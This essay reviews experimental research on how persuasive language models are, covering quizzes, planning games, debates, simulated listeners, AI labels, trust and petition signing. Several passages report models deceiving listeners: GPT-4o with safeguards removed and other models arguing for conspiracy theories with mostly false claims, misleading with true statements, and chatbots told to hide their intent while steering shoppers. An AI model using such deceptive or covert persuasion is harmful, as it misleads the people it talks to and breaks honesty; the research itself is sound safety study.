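In policy conversations there is no right answer, so listeners lose nothing by being persuaded. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave listeners a reason to resist by rewarding them for correct answers in a quiz. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten questions with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer. For each question,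 a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

Participants chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

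A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat humans overall, though it did when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first study instead of recruiting new persuaders. Both models are older than most of those in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies.

The human persuaders here wrote an average of 14 words per question, and Claude wrote 70. The ratio between the debaters and the models was about the same, so the amount of text could explain this result too. Liu and colleagues propose a different explanation, that Claude expressed more conviction. They found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than humans did, and that persuaders who used these words more succeeded more often.

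To compare the explanations, they estimated how much of Claude's lead passed through each feature of its writing. The method multiplies how much more of a feature Claude used by how strongly that feature was associated with persuasion. When they considered five features together, words of extreme conviction accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead, and this was the only contribution they could distinguish from zero. The estimate for the amount of text was larger, at 4.8 points, but its plausible range ran from −1.4 to 10.9, probably because Claude wrote so much more than almost any human that they couldn't separate the effect of writing a lot from the effect of being Claude. The analysis is therefore better evidence that words of extreme conviction contributed to Claude's lead than that they mattered more than the amount of text.

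DeepSeek also used these words more often than Claude did and was less persuasive, so conviction can't be the full explanation. It also doesn't easily explain why the limited models in Hackenburg and colleagues' Study 2 lost almost a third of their effect. They had to write less and wait longer, but they weren't told to sound less sure of themselves.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had seen Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before that. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

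Quiz takers knew some of the answers, so they could sometimes tell when the model was wrong. A chatbot that talks to the same people repeatedly, on subjects they know something about, may therefore lose much of the advantage it has in a first conversation.

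## Can models plan a persuasive conversation?

Planning a persuasive conversation means working out what the listener knows and wants, choosing what to tell them and in what order, and adjusting after each reply. A persuader can also succeed without planning, by supplying so many facts that some happen to suit the listener. It is hard to tell the two apart in ordinary political conversations, because a model that makes 37 claims may have picked them for this listener or may make the same claims to everybody. To isolate planning, researchers have used a game in which a persuader who reveals everything loses.

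### A game that punishes saying too much

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames, in which a persuader has to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean understanding behavior through what people believe and want.) The listener is a scripted bot that has information about only some of the proposals' effects and picks whichever proposal best fits its values. It accepts whatever the persuader tells it and answers questions truthfully, but never volunteers information. The persuader is told all the effects and may withhold facts, but can't lie.

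*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about AI policy in which the persuader wants proposal A but the bot initially prefers C. The bot likes safety, fast development and public trust. The table shows one set of effects that fits the example, with 1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. The bot doesn't yet know the effects in bold.

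| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Bot's score at first | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **+1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | **+1** | **+1** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | **−1** | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by telling the bot that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Either fact alone produces a tie, and the bot then sticks with its first choice. If the persuader also mentions both advantages of B, the bot switches to B.

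In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see the bot's information and preferences, so one well-chosen message is enough. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask about them first, because the two facts that persuade one bot wouldn't persuade a bot with a preference against fast development.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine effects, the persuader has to mention two and avoid two others. A persuader who mentions n effects at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

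(7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5%.

The 2026 study tested o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons at length before answering. It also replaced the bot with people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

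| Listener | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Scripted bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was much better than people at working out which facts to mention when it was told the bot's mental state, but it did no better than chance when it had to discover that state itself. The older o1-preview showed the same pattern in the 2025 study, winning 78% of games in which the bot's mental state was revealed and between 10% and 20% of those in which it was hidden (the paper gives inconsistent figures for the hidden games).

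In hidden games against the bot, people asked 6.1 questions and mentioned 2.5 facts on average, while o3 asked 4.7 and mentioned 5.3. People also used the bot's replies. None had won after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models in the 2025 study did about equally well whether they had one message or eight.

The models seem to fail mostly because they don't ask questions. When Moore and colleagues made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking a question and stating a fact, it won 80% of hidden games, about as many as when it was shown the bot's mental state. Showing it one perfectly played game raised its success rate to 60%, but a hint that questions might be useful did not help. Each variation used only 20 games, but the improvements were large. A developer could perhaps fix the problem with some extra training. Both models are also well behind those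 of late 2026, so we can't tell from their scores whether current models still fail.

### People are easier to persuade than the bot

Planning was much less necessary with human listeners. In the hidden version, o3 asked them only about one question every two games and still won roughly half the time.

Moore and colleagues calculated how often the same conversations would have persuaded the bot, a strictly rational listener. When people were assigned values that o3 couldn't see, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. When people acted on their own values, o3 won 66% of all games and would have won 12% with the bot as the listener. Human persuaders won 45% and would have won 4%.

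These gaps probably exaggerate how much persuasion works without planning. When two options are equally good, the bot never changes its mind, while a person might go along with the persuader. The people with assigned values almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so o3 wasn't mostly tricking them. In the games with people's own values, the researchers estimated those values from a short survey and may have got some wrong.

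Some people also helped the persuader by volunteering what they cared about, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment. This left o3 with only the step it was good at, since it was bad at finding out such things itself. The on-screen instructions also told people to listen to the other player when choosing, which an unpaid listener has no particular reason to do.

The samples were also small, with the 94% success rate coming from 18 games. The researchers had to exclude 55% of the games with assigned values and 65% of those with people's own values, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match those values. The clearest finding is that o3 could persuade people while asking them very little. It remains uncertain whether asking more would have worked better.

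*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how useful it is for a model to adjust its argument after each reply. In the study, GPT-5 argued with people, who reported their belief after every message. Of the 84 people whose responses were grouped, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reversed the change. If most of the change comes early, later adjustments can have less effect. But answering the same question after every message may have made people stick to their answers.

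### Debating well without following the argument

A debater also has to plan the argument itself and track which points support each other and which the opponent has answered. Models seem to be worse at this than their debating suggests. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had models debate people informally and then tested the models' understanding of those debates. The models argued coherently and changed the beliefs of both opponents and audiences, but they could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

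Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared two ways of choosing a winner in 192 debates between humans and models on a UK political topic. In 9,702 comparisons, crowdworkers mostly found the models more persuasive. The models did much worse when a program judged the debates by formal rules of argument, and humans remained competitive. Letting models look up information, or having several models work together, widened the gap between the crowdworkers' judgments and the program's.

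The crowdworkers reported how persuasive the debaters seemed, which is an unreliable guide to whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the two studies together suggest that people don't tally points the way a formal judge does. A persuader who leaves an objection unanswered may be just as persuasive if the listener doesn't notice.

Models also have trouble working out the structure of a debate they are only observing. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank arguments in real debates without telling them which ones attacked or supported others. They partly succeeded, but the results depended heavily on the debate's length and the order of the arguments.

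Developers can supply some of the missing structure. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which was built for American competitive policy debate, where teams defend a detailed plan with quoted evidence. Separate groups of AI agents handle each part of the case, such as the problem, why nobody is solving it and how the plan would help. The agents search more than three million pieces of evidence from real tournaments, and a reviewing agent sends weak drafts back. For each later speech, the system gets the full transcript so far.

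Five debate coaches rated the quality of three DeepDebater arguments at 4.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for three human ones. DeepDebater also won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written opening cases, with Google's Gemini as the judge. Nobody measured whether a listener's opinion changed, although the paper's title includes the word "superpersuasive". The designers also planned the order of work in advance, so the results show that a fixed plan can organize a long argument, but not that a model can work out what a particular listener needs.

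### Reasoning and training with simulated listeners

Current models can reason privately before they answer, which seems to give them a chance to plan. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested whether this reasoning helps models persuade other models. On factual questions, the persuader tried to move another model from a correct answer to a particular wrong one. On questions of opinion, it tried to change the other model's stance.

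Showing the persuader's reasoning to the listener raised the success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%. But meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion over and over gave 70.9%. Content still mattered somewhat, since substituting another model's reasoning about the same question reduced the rate to 32.4%.

Reasoning that the listener couldn't see is a better test of planning. On the factual questions, it lowered the success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini and 2.4 for a Qwen model, and raised it by 1.7 for a Hunyuan model, so thinking first gave no consistent advantage. But each attempt was a single message, so the models had no replies to plan for. The model listeners also seem to have been more easily swayed by longer messages than people are. In Costello and colleagues' conversations with people about conspiracy theories, halving the text made little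 difference.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their test on Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the prosecutor example. One model argues for a claim, and a second model, the listener, states its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuader's gain is how far the listener's position moves in the persuader's favor. With a small Llama model as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three. GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62.

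Stronger models gained more from the extra rounds. This might reflect planning, but they may just have had more arguments left to use. Cheng and You found that larger models repeated themselves less from one round to the next, which fits either explanation.

They also trained an even smaller Llama model by rewarding it whenever it moved the listener. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, still well below GPT-4o's. The gain also rose with listeners it had not practiced on, from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen model.

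The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small model moved Mistral by 1.34 points, further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. The test also omits the hardest part of Bayesian persuasion, in which the persuader commits to a procedure and the listener allows for its bias. The reward depends only on the listener's final position, so a trick that works on language models would earn as much reward as a good plan.

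### What simulated listeners can show

Simulated listeners are cheap to run. Researchers can start hundreds of them from the same opinion, change one thing and run the conversation again. They can also test harmful topics without exposing anyone to them. The scripted bot in MindGames suits its purpose because its rules determine exactly what a persuader has to do. But when a language model plays a person, its reactions may not match how real people would react.

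One way to check that guess is to see whether models respond to the same arguments as people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where posters publicly mark the replies that changed their view. Only one reply in each pair had done so. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. GPT-5.5 did best but was right only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to new content.

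This is a hard test, since even professional campaigners can barely predict which messages will persuade. The data may also make the models look worse than they are. A poster who didn't mark a reply as successful may never have read it, and a model that reads every reply can't reproduce the effect of skipping some.

Moore and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested a program that only repeated one sentence saying the proposition was true or false. On average, this changed the belief of an ordinary model playing the listener more than GPT-5's arguments did. For example, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition raised the listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03.

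In a ranking based on this listener, the crude persuader came second, behind only one of the five leading models tested. It came last with a different simulated listener, which tracked its beliefs in an explicit network of probabilities. The researchers did not try the crude persuader on people. They only assumed that people would resist it, which seems safe to assume of a bare sentence repeated four times.

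GPT-5.4 also rated the listener with explicit beliefs 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the ordinary model listener. But all the simulators did about equally well at matching the final beliefs of people who had started from similar positions. A simulator can therefore get the average result roughly right while reacting to the wrong things. That is dangerous if a developer uses it to train a persuader, which may learn to rely on whatever the simulator overreacts to.

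Even an accurate simulation of belief change would leave out most of what makes people hard to persuade, such as fatigue, the option to close the window and doubts about who is paying for the chatbot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model trust built up in a relationship, threats to the listener's identity or listeners' reliance on cues instead of arguments. Future simulators may be able to include these factors. Researchers could program a simulated listener to leave when bored, but they would need data from unpaid people to know when it should leave.

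### How developers test for persuasion

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they check before releasing a model. OpenAI once rated GPT-4o a "medium" persuasion risk, but removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives ratings under that framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the later GPT-6 Astra reports the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model's persuasiveness alone would not trigger the extra safeguards that such a rating requires.

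Google DeepMind considers manipulation before releasing models, and for Gemini 3 Pro it drew on Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with people. Such experiments are much better evidence than ratings or simulations.

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could score arguments for persuasiveness in place of people. According to Cheng and You, its scores did not match human judgments well. This is another reason for developers to be careful about replacing people with models in these tests.

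Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats persuasion and manipulation as one of seven risk areas. It puts most of the 18 models it tested in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and none in the "red zone", which would mean stopping. Its definition counts large shifts in the opinions of either humans or models. Separate thresholds for humans and models would be safer, because the two can react so differently.

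Another approach, the APE test described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* from the research group FAR.AI, has a model talk to a simulated person about harmful topics and records whether the model tries to persuade them. This avoids the problem of unrealistic listeners, because the result doesn't depend on whether the simulated person changes their mind. The test is a good way to check a model's safeguards, but it doesn't measure how skilled the model is at persuading.

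### How much planning persuasion needs

Most of the persuasion researchers have measured seems to need little planning. o3 persuaded people while asking them almost no questions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving models information about the listener in advance increased persuasion by less than half a scale point.

There is some evidence that planning could make models more persuasive. o3 did best of all when it could see what people valued, though that result comes from few games. Coached debaters were also as persuasive as the slowed-down models while making fewer than half as many checkable claims, possibly because they chose their arguments better.

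A model can make up for not knowing the listener by making many claims. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of mattering to a particular person. A model that makes 37 claims then has a 98% chance of including at least one that matters, compared with 27% for a model that makes three. When the listener is paid to take part in the conversation, the model can usually make all 37.

A persuader whose listener will read only a few sentences has to choose which points to make, so planning may help more outside experiments than in them. But the persuader usually has to ask a question to find out what the listener cares about, and an impatient listener may leave before answering.

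## Experiments on trust in the persuader

In the courtroom model, persuasion collapses once the listener's trust falls below a certain level. If people distrust AI enough, a chatbot with excellent arguments could fail to persuade them as soon as they learn it is an AI. Experiments have found little sign of this so far. Telling people that an AI wrote a message, or that they are talking to one, barely changes how much they change their views, and in some conversations it seems to make them easier to persuade.

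People can trust a claim, the speaker who makes it, or a technology in general, and they can trust one of these without trusting the others. Someone who thinks chatbots often get things wrong may still believe a chatbot's answer about immigration law if it sounds right, while someone who relies on ChatGPT every day may distrust a chatbot run by a political party. Experiments that label messages "AI-generated" mainly test trust in the technology, since the label doesn't reveal who paid for a message or whether its claims are true.

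### Labels on written messages

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that people would find a message less persuasive if they were told an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially if the label called the human an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they thought no worse of the advice and were just as willing to use it. Both experiments measured people's impressions rather than whether they changed their minds.

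Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured how much a message changed readers' support for a policy. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but the researchers randomly told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

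Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, and by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Roughly nine in ten people believed the label they saw, so the results can't be explained by people overlooking the labels.

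This doesn't prove that AI authorship makes no difference. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed their label, the AI label's disadvantage relative to the human label grew to 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 3.7-point disadvantage to a 0.1-point advantage. Older participants also responded 3.1 points less to the AI label than to the human one, though age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked.

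The comparison with no label is the relevant one for laws that require AI labels, such as the EU's AI Act. It is a weaker test of trust, because 31% of the people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message, and another 30% weren't sure.

Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and they described the AI as an expert. A plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more on a message about abortion. They also suspect that labels could make messages less persuasive if models wrote more personal messages instead of factual ones. That seems plausible, since a moving story about a sick child loses much of its force if the child doesn't exist.

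### Telling listeners who they are talking to, and why

In the tuition experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that called itself an AI or to the same model posing as Nicole, the teacher from El Paso. The two groups differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, so the true difference is probably no larger than about 0.065 points in either direction. Five weeks later the difference was 0.018 points (standard error 0.038). If many participants realized Nicole was an AI, though, the experiment mostly compared two groups who both believed they were talking to an AI.

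Telling people that an AI intends to persuade them should be a harder test of its persuasiveness than telling them it is an AI. In their study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues normally presented the AI as neutral, but in one version they told 132 participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. It fell by about 12 points in two other versions, one in which the researchers framed the conversation as a debate and one in which they told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. Chance could explain all of these differences. The results somewhat weaken the worry that the AI in Lin and colleagues' election study persuaded participants only because they thought it was neutral.

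The experiments' results all point in the same direction, but some experiments could have missed a much larger loss of persuasive effect than others. The table compares each study's estimated loss with the largest loss within its range of uncertainty.

| Comparison | Usual effect | Estimated loss | Largest plausible loss | As a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label or no label (Gallegos and colleagues) | 9.7 of 100 | None | 1.7 | 18% |
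| AI label or human expert label (Gallegos and colleagues) | 9.7 of 100 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 30% |
| Chatbot calls itself an AI or a human (Chen and colleagues) | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.00 | 0.065 | 18% |
| AI with a declared aim or a neutral AI (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 of 100 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 56% |

Knowing that a persuader is an AI therefore probably reduces its effect in the tuition conversation by less than a fifth. But the effect could fall by half when listeners know the AI is meant to change their minds, without the experiment detecting the drop.

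*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports shopping experiments in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce how often people chose the products that a chatbot promoted. Most participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% noticed. But the participants were choosing a book to receive, so a bad recommendation would have done them little harm, and people might take a label more seriously when choosing a mortgage.

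### Why people may argue less with an AI

Some research suggests that being seen as an AI is an advantage. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages against their own views when they thought an AI had written them. Participants considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on labels, because people can be receptive to a message without being changed by it.

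*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a different advantage, which has little to do with trust. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher, and a co-author had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. They told some participants that their chat partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both conditions and always argued against the participant's initial position, so the conditions differed only in what participants believed about their partner.

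People who thought they were talking to an AI expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino gives the direction of these results but not their size, so it isn't clear whether the advantage is large enough to matter to a campaign.

The proposed reason is that people think an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025) reports the same belief among consumers dealing with companies' automated decisions. Arguing is satisfying partly because it might change someone's mind, so arguing with a machine seems like wasted effort. But arguing also makes people come up with reasons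 for their own view, which strengthens it, so people who don't bother to argue are less protected against persuasion.

To test this explanation, the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Participants then argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. These experiments help rule out the reverse explanation, that people wrote fewer objections because the AI had already convinced them.

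The one-way result fits what Gallegos and colleagues found, because their readers couldn't reply either. The tuition experiment is harder to explain, since participants could answer the chatbot and it still was no more persuasive when it called itself an AI. The chatbot's habit of praising objections and asking questions may have discouraged people from arguing with Nicole too. Or people may care more about immigration than about when to exercise, and so defend their view against anyone.

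If Tomaino is right, the advantage depends on people believing that there is little point in arguing with a chatbot. That belief may not last, because chatbots often change their answers when users contradict them, and people who notice this may see more point in arguing.

### Believing false claims

Listeners who are wary of AI can't use their caution well if they can't tell which claims are false. Research on conspiracy theories gives the clearest evidence, because researchers have had models argue both for and against them.

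In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. If these conversations worked because the arguments were true, a model arguing for a conspiracy theory should be much less persuasive.

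*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it.

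Fact-checking software rated the claims in these conversations. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
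| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 points even though almost 90% of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 lowered belief because in most conversations it did not follow its instructions and argued against the theory.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while its effect when arguing against them stayed about the same. This was partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. But when it argued for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as the ordinary model. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context, and a listener who checked each claim separately would find little wrong.

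Listeners didn't seem to notice the deception. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments stronger than those who heard the case against it, and said they had learned more. Both groups rated the AI about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those who heard the case for the theory, compared with 0.37 in the other group. This may be because participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the misleading model was agreeing with them while the honest one contradicted them.

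Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result in the contests with expert persuaders on ordinary political topics, where the correlation between inaccuracy and suspicion of lying was only 0.05. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. However, listeners judged their partner only as a whole, so they may have doubted particular claims without accusing the partner of making things up. People can also catch errors on subjects they know, as the quiz takers did with Claude.

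People seem to need more trust to repeat a claim in public than to believe it. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance, although both models had moved private belief by more than 20 points. Nobody actually posted anything, so these figures reflect only what people said they would do.

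### Does AI persuade only people who trust it?

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, make a much stronger claim about trust, that this persuasion happens "via trust in AI and emotional appeals". In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italians talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each participant discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about math, and kept the same topic throughout. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Trust in language models was the strongest positive predictor of reported opinion change.

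Carrillo and colleagues' study design doesn't support the title's claim that AI persuades *only* susceptible people. They would have to show that everyone else was not persuaded, which they couldn't do without a control group. They also relied on participants' own reports of how much they had changed, and people who trust AI may simply be more willing to say it influenced them. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the measure as a subjective sense of having been influenced.

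Trust was also not randomly assigned, so the study can't show that persuasion worked through trust. Participants answered the questions about trust before every conversation, so from the second week on, their answers could reflect how earlier conversations had gone. The evidence on emotional appeals is also only correlational, and it comes from software that scored the emotional tone of the text.

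Talk2AI may not have tested persuasion in the usual sense either, because its conversations were closer to tutoring sessions than to attempts to win an argument. The researchers designed the assistants to encourage people to reflect on their own reasoning, and the website offered ready-made replies for challenging the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

Some people may still be more susceptible to persuasion than others. The traits and conversation features that the researchers measured explained 17% of the variation in reported change, and adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%. This means some participants consistently reported more influence than others, mostly for reasons that the researchers didn't measure.

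The conspiracy experiments offer better evidence on who can be persuaded. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments in which an AI tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, with 2,594 participants and randomly assigned control groups. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 2.1 points more persuasion. But people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the average) were still persuaded by 10.7 points relative to the control group.

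The study with models arguing on both sides had a similar result. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method to predict how far each participant's belief would move. Even in the quarter predicted to move least, belief in a conspiracy theory differed by 17.5 points between people who heard the case for it and people who heard the case against it, compared with 39.1 points in the quarter predicted to move most. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent AI users moved less. Regular use may teach people where models go wrong, but frequent users may also differ from others in many ways.

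Researchers measured trust in these experiments too but didn't vary it, so the results don't show that making people trust AI more would make them easier to persuade. The results do show that the word "only" is too strong, at least for conspiracy theories.

### Relationships, sponsors and repeated deception

In almost all of these experiments, listeners encountered an unfamiliar persuader once, in a study run by researchers. They may have trusted the researchers not to let anyone mislead them, and extended that trust to the chatbot. A voter who gets an unexpected text message doesn't have that reason to trust the sender.

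**Long relationships.** Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion takes place between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. An assistant that someone has relied on for a year might also be more persuasive, or its user might have learned its weaknesses. The closest evidence is Talk2AI, in which participants had four weekly conversations and mostly stayed near their original level of conviction. But the study had no control group and no model that was clearly trying to persuade them, so it provides little evidence about what a determined persuader could achieve.

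**Known sponsors.** A "Sponsored" label or a warning that the AI wants to change your mind reveals a motive but doesn't name a sponsor the listener dislikes. Researchers could test whether the sponsor matters by giving everyone the same chatbot and telling them, at random, that it works for a university, their own party or the other party. Petty and Cacioppo's work suggests that the sponsor would matter most to listeners who don't care enough to weigh the arguments, and such listeners are probably more common outside paid studies.

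**Repeated deception.** After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, then had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People were therefore willing to believe an AI minutes after learning that another had deceived them. However, the researchers had vouched for the correction, and a deceived customer or voter could not count on that. The study also did not test how people would respond if they caught the same chatbot lying several times over a few months.

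## Experiments that measure actions

People can agree with a cause and still do nothing for it. Campaigns, charities and shops usually want them to act, so several experiments have tested whether people would sign, donate or choose a product right after talking to a model. These experiments found large effects on actions that took little effort or money, and they suggest that the arguments that change opinions most may not be the ones that get people to act.

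### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, one from September 2025 and one from March 2026. Each experiment used eight real petitions from campaign groups, with ten different petitions across the two. They covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of pigs. In most conversations, a model tried to persuade the participant to sign a randomly chosen petition without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes.

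The survey then asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could open a petition page, where they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which is a much stricter measure than asking people whether they would sign. But the researchers did not store the names, so they could not check later whether people had given real ones.

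The table shows how much the persuasive conversations changed each outcome, compared with the neutral ones.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8% of people | +19.7% of people |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organization, not elsewhere | +11.3% of people | +6.1% of people |
| Donating part of one's own bonus | +£0.08 on average | Not measured |
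| Clicking repeatedly to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and prompts designed to get people to act, so it's unclear which of these changes contributed to its higher signing figure.

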